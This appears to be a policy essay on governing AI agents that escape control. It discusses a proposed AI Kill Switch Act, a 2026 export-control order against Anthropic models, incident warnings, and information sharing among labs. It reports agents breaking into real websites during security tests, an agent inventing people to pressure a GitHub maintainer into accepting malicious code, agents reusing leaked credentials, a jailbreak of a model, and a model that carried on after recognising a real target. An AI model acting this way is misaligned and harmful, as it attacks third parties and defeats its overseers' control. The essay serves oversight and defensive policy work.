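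### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They cited the attack on Hugging Face when they announced the bill on 23 July, but the text Lieu posted is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026).

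The bill would require certain companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. The companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power or moving users to an earlier version.

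In an emergency, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps. The Secretary would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. They would have to find that one of four kinds of incident had already occurred:

- The AI system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
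- It behaved in a way that its developer or operator did not intend, and caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- It concealed an ability, intention or action from a system meant to monitor it or shut it down.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve its records and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance and report to Congress. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The order would stay in force during reconsideration, so a mistaken shutdown could easily last a week.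 The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

The last kind of incident is very broad. It has no minimum level of damage, and AI models fairly often pursue goals their developers did not intend, usually with trivial results. The proportionality requirement would have to be the main safeguard against excessive orders. But the Secretary could not issue an emergency order merely because an incident was likely. In the invented example, the government would have to wait until the agents had done something on the list, even if the probability of $2 billion of harm was already far above 2.4%.

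#### Whether it reaches hosts

The bill applies to a company that operates a qualifying AI system, or a product that includes one, and offers that system to others, for example through a "hosted service". The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, counting its affiliates' revenue. A system qualifies if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices.

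The bill never mentions cloud or compute providers. A host that only rents out machines probably does not "operate" the AI system its customer runs on them, so the Secretary could not order it to cut the customer off. Amazon might be covered as a reseller of Claude, if that business brings in enough money, but the order would apply to the access to Claude that Amazon sells. Modal would almost certainly fall outside the bill. The department would have to update the definitions every year and might try to add hosts, though a court could decide that adding them was more than an update.

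The announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office also presents the bill as a rule for developers. It quotes a supporter who describes the bill as requiring "the largest AI developers" to be able to contain their systems.

The bill might not have covered the developer in July either. Its four kinds of incident all exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also points out that OpenAI had not released the model, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The government could have replied that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, happens in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have had a good argument.

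The bill's most important omission is a backup for when a developer has lost control of its system and can't carry out the order. The Secretary can fine the developer or ask the Attorney General to sue, but neither will stop the agents. The host may be able to stop them. A better bill would let the Secretary order a host to suspend a named account or workload when the developer can't or won't stop the system and the likely harm is severe. This would largely solve the incentive problem, because the host would no longer be choosing between its own interests and everyone else's. It would also avoid most of the privacy problem, because the host would not have to search for anything. In return, the law should protect a host that obeys from lawsuits and compensate innocent customers, neither of which the present bill does.

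At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. PRIA's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists 12 cosponsors by 19 October, ten Democrats and two Republicans, and no votes. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, wants the bill passed before this Congress ends in early January, or he will have to reintroduce it. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on the oversight of frontier AI. Its sponsors and Lieu have disagreed over how far federal rules should override state ones.

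### The June 2026 directive

Six weeks before Lieu introduced his bill, the US government used a law written for other purposes to force a frontier model offline. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work.

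Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a scheduled call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

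Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials that evening or the next morning. A Reuters story published by Arab News, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns. Amazon said that governments often ask for its advice on security and that it does not discuss the details. The Commerce Department issued the order, but these reports describe Amazon talking to the White House, the Treasury and unnamed officials, not to Commerce.

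On Friday 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models. Anthropic did not, and a letter from Commerce arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as barring every foreign national from using either model, including those in the United States and those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone that evening. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

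The government was worried about what a person might get Fable to do. No model had misbehaved or acted outside its developer's control, and the order went to the developer, not to a host. But it was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, and it is evidence for two objections to giving anyone a legal power to shut AI systems down.

#### Overbroad orders

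One technique for finding software flaws led to two models being unavailable for about two and a half weeks. Anthropic put the number of users in the hundreds of millions.

Anthropic later tested how much danger the technique had created. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight of the other models Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, gave it some outside support. She read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the problem seriously and pausing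 access.

Even if the government was right about the danger, the order was poorly suited to addressing it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that Commerce most likely relied on a 2018 export law that lets the department privately notify a company that it needs a licence. Commerce often uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Because export law concerns foreigners, the letter restricted users by nationality. As written, it cut off a Canadian engineer at Anthropic but did not stop an American criminal from using the jailbreak.

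A narrower order needs less evidence to justify it. In the invented example, if disabling a model for everybody because of a false alarm cost $1 billion instead of $50 million, society's threshold would rise from 2.4% to 33%. An official with weak evidence should therefore look for a smaller step, such as suspending one account or blocking one kind of request. Anthropic eventually did the latter with a new filter, which stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. Building and testing the filter took time, so a short pause might still have been reasonable if the danger had been as great as the government feared.

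The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have authorised the June order, because none of the four kinds of incident it covers had occurred. But it would not have prevented the order either, since it does not change the export law. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, testified in July that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). If officials can choose between a careful procedure and a quick private letter, they may well choose the letter. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in a statute. Such a statute would restrain officials only if it also limited their use of other laws to do the same thing.

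#### Informants and hosts with something to gain

Amazon hosts Anthropic and is one of its largest investors, so it could lose a lot of money from a crackdown. But it also develops its own AI models, which might benefit from a rival's trouble. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected the call to lead to export controls. His behaviour is consistent with an ordinary security concern, especially since Amazon had told Anthropic first. Axios did not name the five other companies, but any that competed with Anthropic may have had a simpler motive than Amazon's.

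It is also unclear how much the calls mattered. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had assessed the risk itself. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable's release. Jassy's call may have prompted a decision that parts of the government already wanted to make.

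An informant's motives matter less when others can check the claim. Here, others could test whether Fable added any danger by running Amazon's technique on Fable and on weaker models. Anthropic made that comparison, but the government had given it only verbal evidence by the time it had to comply. A shutdown law should require officials to give the developer the evidence, have their own experts try to reproduce it, and record any financial interest the informant has. If an incident is moving too fast for these steps, the order could take effect immediately and expire after a few days unless the experts confirm the finding.

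A host that decides for itself has the same conflicts of interest. In the invented example, suppose the host also owns part of the developer and would lose a further $500 million on its shares if it suspended the developer by mistake. It would wait until it was about 96% sure that the alarm was correct. If it instead owned no shares but sold a competing model, and would gain $60 million of the developer's business, it would profit from the suspension even if the alarm were false. A fine for inaction would reduce the investor's reluctance to suspend, but it would also give the competitor a respectable excuse to do so. Immunity would help the competitor even more, because bad faith is hard to prove when a company can point to a genuine alarm.

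This is a good reason for a public authority to make the finding and for the host only to carry it out. But the government may not be neutral either. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Just Security noted speculation that the June order singled the company out. Commerce had not published the order or its reasons, which made the suspicion hard to dispel. Court review would help, but a company might be shut out of a market for weeks before a judge ruled.

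An agreed scale of severity would make it harder for officials or competitors to exaggerate a problem. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily they could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first measure. A scale for misbehaving agents would need different measures, including whether the developer can still stop the agent and how quickly it is reaching new victims. The companies drafting the jailbreak scale all have a financial stake in it, so an independent body should set the final version of any such scale that the government uses as a basis for shutdown orders.

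## Warning the developer, the victims and the authorities

No one can switch off a misbehaving agent until someone tells them about it, and a mistaken warning does much less damage than a mistaken suspension.

### What a useful warning contains

Suppose a host finds that one of its machines is guessing passwords on a clinic's patient portal. The host could give the clinic the machine's address and say that the machine has tried 4,000 passwords since 14:10 and is still trying, that two seem to have worked, and that the host doesn't yet know who controls the program. The clinic can immediately block the address and reset the two passwords without knowing whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent.

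Anyone sending a warning has to consider what they know, how certain they are, who should hear it, and how soon. If an attack is still going on, it makes sense to pass on weak evidence within minutes, as long as the sender says it is weak. The sender can take a day to check the evidence first if the attack ended months ago.

A warning should go to those who can stop the harm and those who may suffer it, usually the victim, the owner of the machine and, if known, the developer. Warning an authority is most useful when none of them answers or when the sender can't identify the victims. The court in *Tarasoff* gave therapists a similar choice between warning the victim and telling the police.

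A warning, unlike an accusation, can leave open who is responsible. A company that combines the two will act more slowly, because its lawyers will want proof before it names a competitor, and a victim such as a clinic can't wait for that. A warning also differs from public disclosure, which reaches everybody, including people who might copy the attack and possibly the agent itself, if it can read the web. Unlike continuing exchange between firms, which mainly concerns future incidents, a warning is about the current one.

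### The Morris worm and the first CERT

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It spread much faster than he intended and overloaded the machines it reached. A common estimate is that it infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

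The warning came from the person who knew the most about the worm, and it contained the information people needed. It failed because it could only be sent over the network the worm was attacking. Meanwhile, experts at several universities were analyzing the worm but struggled to reach one another because many sites had disconnected from the network.

Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, set up a computer emergency response team, or CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It gave people one place to call at any hour. Many countries now have a national team of this kind, and large companies have their own. Practice varies, but a coordination centre that receives a report typically does the following:

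1. It records the report, gives it a case number and tells the sender that somebody has read it.
2. It checks whether the problem is real, whether it is still going on, how serious it is and whether anyone else has reported it.
3. It finds a person to contact at each affected organisation, often by looking up who has registered an internet address.
4. It sends each of them the information they need, leaving out the sender's name if the sender wants that.
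5. It collects their replies, compares their evidence and chases those who haven't answered.
6. It publishes advice if other people need to protect themselves, then closes the case.

Comparing evidence might have helped most in July 2026. OpenAI and Hugging Face recognised on 20 July that they were dealing with the same incident by matching stolen credentials and other traces. A coordination centre could have made the match earlier if Hugging Face had given it the server names from its logs and OpenAI had reported that test agents had taken over one of its own servers. Neither company would have had to publish anything. But the centre would have needed both reports, and on 5 July OpenAI thought the problem was internal.

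### Private notice, labels and abuse desks

Cybersecurity researchers usually report software flaws through a well-established process called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker gets time to prepare a fix, and then one or both publish the details so that users know to install it. The Carnegie Mellon team normally publishes 45 days after the first report, even if there is no fix. Google's Project Zero, a group that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. Without a deadline, a maker could leave its customers exposed indefinitely, but publishing immediately would help attackers.

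This routine of private notice first and publication later, which OpenAI followed with JFrog in July, should continue to work for flaws that agents find in other companies' products, but it fits an agent's own behaviour badly. A 45-day wait makes no sense when an agent, unlike a software flaw, may move to another victim within hours. The victim also can't change the model by installing an update. Private notice should still come before publication, but the private stage has to shrink from weeks to hours while an attack continues.

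People who send sensitive warnings often mark them with labels from the Traffic Light Protocol, which show how widely recipients may share the information. FIRST, an international association of response teams, maintains the current version.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
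| AMBER | People in the organisation and among its clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels work almost unchanged for AI incidents. A host that has found stolen passwords could send them to Hugging Face under AMBER, which would let Hugging Face tell the customers who have to replace them. RED would protect the passwords better, but the recipient couldn't forward them to the engineer on call. The labels have no legal force of their own, so a sender who doesn't trust the recipient should leave out the most sensitive details.

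Hosts also have abuse desks, which take complaints about what customers do on the hosts' machines. Under a convention dating from 1997, people can send complaints about a company's network to an email address beginning "abuse@", and the public registers of internet addresses list similar contacts. Victims of an attack need the desk because they may know only an IP address that belongs to Amazon or Google, while the host knows which customer was using it. The host will rarely give the customer's name to a stranger, but it can forward the complaint. These inboxes receive a lot of spam and automated mail, and a victim may get nothing back except a case number.

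### Tracing an agent to its owner

All these procedures depend on a complaint about an internet address eventually reaching someone responsible for what happened there. Agents have made that much less reliable. On 17 June, agents looking for school statistics made more than 200,000 requests to a US Education Department website through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that can fetch pages on request. The department's staff could have traced that traffic to Portugal and complained to the archive, whose staff did not know what was happening.

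Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, reconstructed the episode from the archive's records for Transluce. One request included a crude SQL injection, which is an attempt to insert a database command into an ordinary query. The requests matched a question in a research benchmark that Google had published, so a hasty investigator might have contacted Google by mistake. But more than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning "oai", which pointed to OpenAI, though a tag isn't conclusive on its own because anyone can add one.

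In an earlier Transluce investigation, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined records from a service that scans suspicious web addresses. They found attempted hacks against three providers of public data. They linked two of these to a group of agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged, because the targets, tactics and timing matched, but did not link the third, against the University of New Mexico. Their timeline also separates stronger evidence from moderate evidence. A recipient can use such grading to decide how much effort to spend before calling a particular lab.

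It isn't always clear which lab to warn. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists an October incident in which an unknown model, run by an unknown operator, searched through historical newspapers. Another entry identifies MiniMax, GLM and Grok as the models that tried to get past a US environmental agency's registration and bot checks. But knowing the model may not reveal who was running it. Anyone can download some models and run them on rented machines. The developer can't stop those copies, so the company hosting them is the better one to warn.

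Victims have even less information. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that, in one test the security start-up Irregular ran for OpenAI, models broke into a real website because it had the same name as a fictional company in the exercise. The website's owner could hardly have guessed the reason for the break-in.

A national computer emergency response team (CERT) could take reports from people who don't know whom to call, if each large lab gave it a contact who answers at any hour and can search the lab's logs. The CERT could then ask every lab the same question, such as whether its agents had connected to a certain address at a certain time. The victim would not have to accuse anyone, and a lab that wasn't involved could answer no.

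### How warnings reached people in 2026

On 28 September, Transluce warned Canada about the attempted attacks on its national library and archives on 28 May and 9 June. Agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911 had made 899 requests, 13 of which carried attack code. Cable and colleagues left open whether the agents were OpenAI's, but their report gave the dates, target and nature of the attack, which was enough for Canada to search its logs.

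Ortutay reports that the government found no sign anyone had compromised its systems. *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* (Nichols, 2026) reports a similar answer from the country's security agency. OpenAI said it had given Canadian officials an initial briefing.

Transluce was working from archives and could not have seen the attempts as they happened, so its warning came four months later, too late to stop them. Late warnings still have some value because outsiders often can't tell how far an intruder got. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours tracing related activity for the company Asymmetric Security using only public data. Some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible, so the investigators could not rule out access to sensitive data, which only the owners of the affected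 systems could check.

Transluce published its Canadian findings two days after telling the government. The attempt on the Education Department became public on 25 September, the same day Transluce reported it to the department. Coordinated disclosure usually allows much more time. Publishing so quickly was probably justified here because the attempts were rudimentary and had failed, and because Transluce had seen similar traffic as recently as 16 September, which gave other website owners a reason to check their logs. It would have been reckless if the agents had found a working way in.

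#### A detailed email in the wrong inbox

OpenAI's warning to Australia shows that a developer can know exactly what happened and still fail to communicate it. One of OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare statistics portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, 29 days later, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

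The email described how the model had got in, what it had read and what OpenAI had found no evidence of, and offered a briefing. But OpenAI sent it at 2:42 a.m. to an address where the public reports security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day and first saw the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email.

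Services Australia had a security operations centre that worked around the clock, so a phone call might have saved most of the first 36 hours. The agency is also partly to blame for how slowly the warning got from its inbox to the rest of the government. But OpenAI alone was responsible for the 29 days before the email, which made up most of the delay. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

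#### A government tester with agents of its own

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was much quicker to notice what its agents were doing. On the morning of 28 July its security staff spotted data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. The institute's incident report (2026) found that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

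In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It invented several people to press the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. The agents had been active since 25 July, up to three days before the institute raised the alarm, and the maintainer's caution protected the project in the meantime.

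The institute told GitHub about its findings before publishing them in early August, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had dealt with. The institute was right to tell GitHub first. One agent had left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents had found and followed them, so publishing before the clean-up could have helped others do the same. GitHub could also reach its users directly, so the institute didn't have to find them. The report doesn't give the date of the warning to GitHub, so it is hard to judge how soon after the discovery it came.

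The institute had an advantage over every other outsider in these cases because it was running the agents itself. It knew which models they were, had transcripts of their actions and could call Anthropic and OpenAI. It had also deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, so it owed GitHub a warning as their operator, not just as a witness.

#### Websites with nobody at the desk

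Some of the affected websites had nobody to receive a warning. Thousands of agents, which OpenAI later confirmed were its own, had exchanged answers during a timed test on a German wiki that Willison describes as dormant. After the story broke in early September, a volunteer group called Swarmchasers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by searching for the agents' odd names and phrases they reused, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The Express Tribune (2026) reported that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI identified 18 previously undisclosed sites. If a site's owner has stopped reading email, its hosting company may be the only useful recipient of a warning.

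A developer's internal categories can also affect who gets a warning. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident and disclosed it the day after making the link. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, it treated the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning that a model had pursued something its developer did not want. The distinction may help researchers, but it makes little difference to someone whose website is full of agents' messages.

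On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for making such cases public, with six examples. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that it came with a new process for raising problems inside the company. Both are improvements, but they don't replace writing to the owner of each affected site, who may never read OpenAI's blog.

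### What the law requires

Several laws now require companies to report serious AI or cybersecurity incidents to an authority. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to follow a similar approach, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity, covers many kinds of important services, including cloud computing.

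| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Duty on a mere witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident involving one of their own models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None, but members of the public may report |
| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | A serious safety incident involving their own models | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | None |
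| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident, such as a death, major damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | None |
| NIS2 | Cloud providers and other covered services | An incident with a significant impact on their own services | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | None, but voluntary reports are possible |

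These deadlines would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI learned of the intrusion only after it had ended. SB 53 might not have applied, because its definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Another part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the July agents met that test. The reports go to officials, so a developer could meet its deadline without telling the victim.

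None of the four laws requires a lab that recognises a rival's agent to report it, even if the lab must report incidents involving its own models. In California, the lab can use the same reporting channel as the public. Under the EU's voluntary code, developers are asked to tell outsiders how to report serious incidents, which should at least help a witness know where to send a report.

NIS2 would require a host to report an agent that broke into the host's own platform and caused serious damage. In July, however, the agents exploited a program that a Modal customer had left open, and Modal's platform kept working. An intrusion can also count under NIS2 if it could cause considerable damage to other people, so a regulator might try to stretch the rule to a case like this, but the rule covers the host's services, not every crime committed with them. Even if the rule applied, the host would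 have to report to the authorities and consider telling its own customers, so Hugging Face would have heard nothing if it wasn't one of them.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to imposing a witness's duty to report. A hosting company, which can include a cloud provider, must promptly inform the police or courts if it learns of something that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. An attack on a hospital's life-support systems would probably qualify, but the theft of source code would not. It is unclear whether an attack that an AI agent carried out without anyone planning it would count as a crime, since crimes usually require a person with some guilty state of mind. A host that saw a life-threatening attack of this kind should report it without waiting for that question to be settled, because it could reasonably suspect that a person was behind it.

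### Whether a witness should have to speak up

The case for a duty to warn is strongest when the host has reasons to say nothing. Warning a victim may embarrass a large customer, invite questions about why the host didn't notice sooner and create a written record for the victim's lawyers. If the host stays silent, it will probably never have to explain itself. Yet the victim may need only one fact, such as which password to cancel, and the host can supply it in a few minutes.

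The main argument against a duty to report is that a company facing a penalty for silence will report everything. Companies already have a duty to report child sexual abuse material, and the American clearing house for those reports received more than 36 million in 2023. Many concerned the same images, and police have complained that many others lacked the details needed to open an investigation. These problems are not a reason for companies to stop reporting abuse material, but an authority receiving reports about AI systems would need to be ready for them.

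A broad duty to report suspicious AI activity could be worse, because an unusual pattern of traffic is much harder to interpret than an image. As an invented example, suppose hosts see a million unusual events a month, 100 of which are real AI incidents, and their monitoring flags 90% of the real ones and 1% of the harmless ones. The authority would receive about 10,090 reports a month, only 90 of them about real incidents. Reading them all at 20 minutes each would take 21 people working full time.

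Suppose hosts had to report only when they could name a target and describe the attack on it. If that rule caught 60% of the real incidents and one harmless event in 10,000, the authority would receive about 160 reports, 60 of them real. One person could read them all in a week and a half. Hosts would report 30 fewer real incidents a month. That is a serious loss, but an authority with 10,000 unread reports might well miss more than 30 real incidents.

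A workable duty would therefore be narrow. A host with specific, credible evidence that one of its machines is attacking an identifiable target would have to tell both the customer and the target, within an hour or so if the attack is still under way. If it couldn't reach the target, it would call the national CERT. The duty should apply whether or not AI is involved, because the host often can't tell and the harm to the target is the same.

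To make honest reporting easier, the law should shield a host from lawsuits over a warning it gave in good faith, provided it stated how sure it was. The law could also copy the NIS2 rule that a voluntary report creates no new obligations for the sender. The duty to warn would also have to include reading credible outside reports, so that a host couldn't avoid the duty by ignoring them.

The same duty is harder to justify for a rival lab, which usually has less direct evidence than the host and could use a public warning to damage a competitor. But if a lab's own investigation finds another company's stolen passwords, it knows who is in danger and should warn them, whether or not the law requires it. It can do so without naming a culprit. If the lab only suspects that a competitor's agents are misbehaving, it should contact that competitor privately, and go to a CERT if the competitor doesn't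 respond.

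## Sharing information between rival labs

In the spring of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all broke into real organisations' systems while taking security tests. The same contractor, Irregular, supplied the test environments, which had internet access when they should have been sealed off. Any lab that noticed could have told the others to check their tests. A rival lab can do little to stop another company's agents, so sharing what it knows may be the most useful thing it can do.

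### One fault in four labs' tests

Anthropic seems to have found the problem first. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search on Thursday 23 July, saw signs that Claude had reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By Friday it had identified three break-ins, the earliest from April. It told Irregular and the three victims on Monday 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

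Irregular then told the other labs. OpenAI (2026) said in a 4 August announcement that Irregular had contacted it on 29 July and had also mentioned related incidents at other labs. Google heard at the end of July. Meta disclosed publicly on 5 August, but Google did not do so until 18 September, seven weeks after Anthropic. Google felt that the hacks did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that a Google executive said the company's security team had contacted the victims.

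There is no public record of any of the four labs privately warning another. In its post, Anthropic encouraged other labs to carry out similar reviews, but by then Irregular had already contacted at least OpenAI. The lessons reached other labs through public announcements and a shared contractor.

If Anthropic had privately warned Irregular on 23 July, when Anthropic stopped its own tests, Irregular might have disconnected the machines up to four days sooner. It is unclear whether any lab's model broke into anything during those days. A sharing agreement would not have shortened most of the delay, which came between April and late July, when nobody had noticed the break-ins.

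Google's silence probably did little harm to the other three labs, because they already knew about the fault. The silence mattered more to companies that design their own tests. The fictional target shared a name with a real company or website in Google's case, OpenAI's case and one of Anthropic's. Anthropic had published that detail in July, so Google's account would mainly have shown that the mistake was common.

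The labs could also have learned from differences between their models. Gemini and an unreleased Anthropic research model stopped when they realised that they had reached real companies. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real but carried on. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents, but researchers would have had somewhat better evidence about which kinds of training make a model stop with results from four labs.

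Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the episode is mostly about managing a supplier, since one badly configured environment caused what looked like four separate failures. A simple remedy would then be for labs to require every testing contractor to tell all its clients about a serious fault within a day, without naming the client that found it. The supplier, Irregular, told its affected clients reasonably quickly but was less open with everyone else. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that on 7 August the company would not say whether the fault had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Google already knew by then that it had been affected too.

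One lab's failure can also contribute directly to another's. During the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol picked up and used a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public. The institute told OpenAI about this on 3 August. A lab that learns its agent has left working credentials on the internet should cancel them at once and tell other labs what to look for, because those labs' agents may find and use the credentials.

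### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The labs had a private channel for sharing information under an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All four of Irregular's affected clients were among the six members that signed the agreement.

The members may share three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a frontier model's safety, security or intended functioning. Examples include jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
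- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. A member might share who is responsible, how they work and what technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum also limits what a member may do with information it receives. It lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security, including improving threat detection, testing models, planning for incidents, strengthening safeguards and fixing flaws in the member's own systems. A lab could use a jailbreak reported by a rival to train its own model to resist it, but could not use the rival's test results to plan a competing product.

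These limits make sharing safer. A lab that describes a weakness in its model gives its competitors information they could use in a sales pitch, and the agreement forbids that use. The published documents do not explain what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. By May the Forum had credited the exchange with concrete improvements at members' firms.

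Outsiders can't check much of this because the Forum hasn't published how many items its members have exchanged, how quickly, or whether all six contribute. Keeping a working jailbreak confidential would be reasonable, but annual totals would reveal very little to an attacker. They would show whether members use the channel often and whether two firms do most of the sharing.

It is also unclear whether the Hugging Face intrusion or the Irregular fault ever went through the channel. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's announcement, AI executives were publicly pressing the company for more information (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Companies outside the Forum had no comparable private route. They include the developers of Grok, GLM and MiniMax, whose models Transluce has also linked to misbehaving agents. The Forum said in February that it intended to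 try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

### Whether an escaped agent fits the agreement

The three categories mostly cover threats to a model and people's misuse of one, so an agent that breaks into a third party's server doesn't fit them well.

Claude's break-ins are hardly a "threat" in the Forum's sense, because nobody was trying to get into the model. They might reveal a vulnerability if the model has a flaw that makes it ignore signs that a target is real. The category of dangerous capabilities fits better, since it includes both cyberattacks and autonomy, but it concerns what a model is able to do. The break-ins involved weak passwords and other basic techniques, so other labs could learn little from them about Claude's abilities that they couldn't have guessed.

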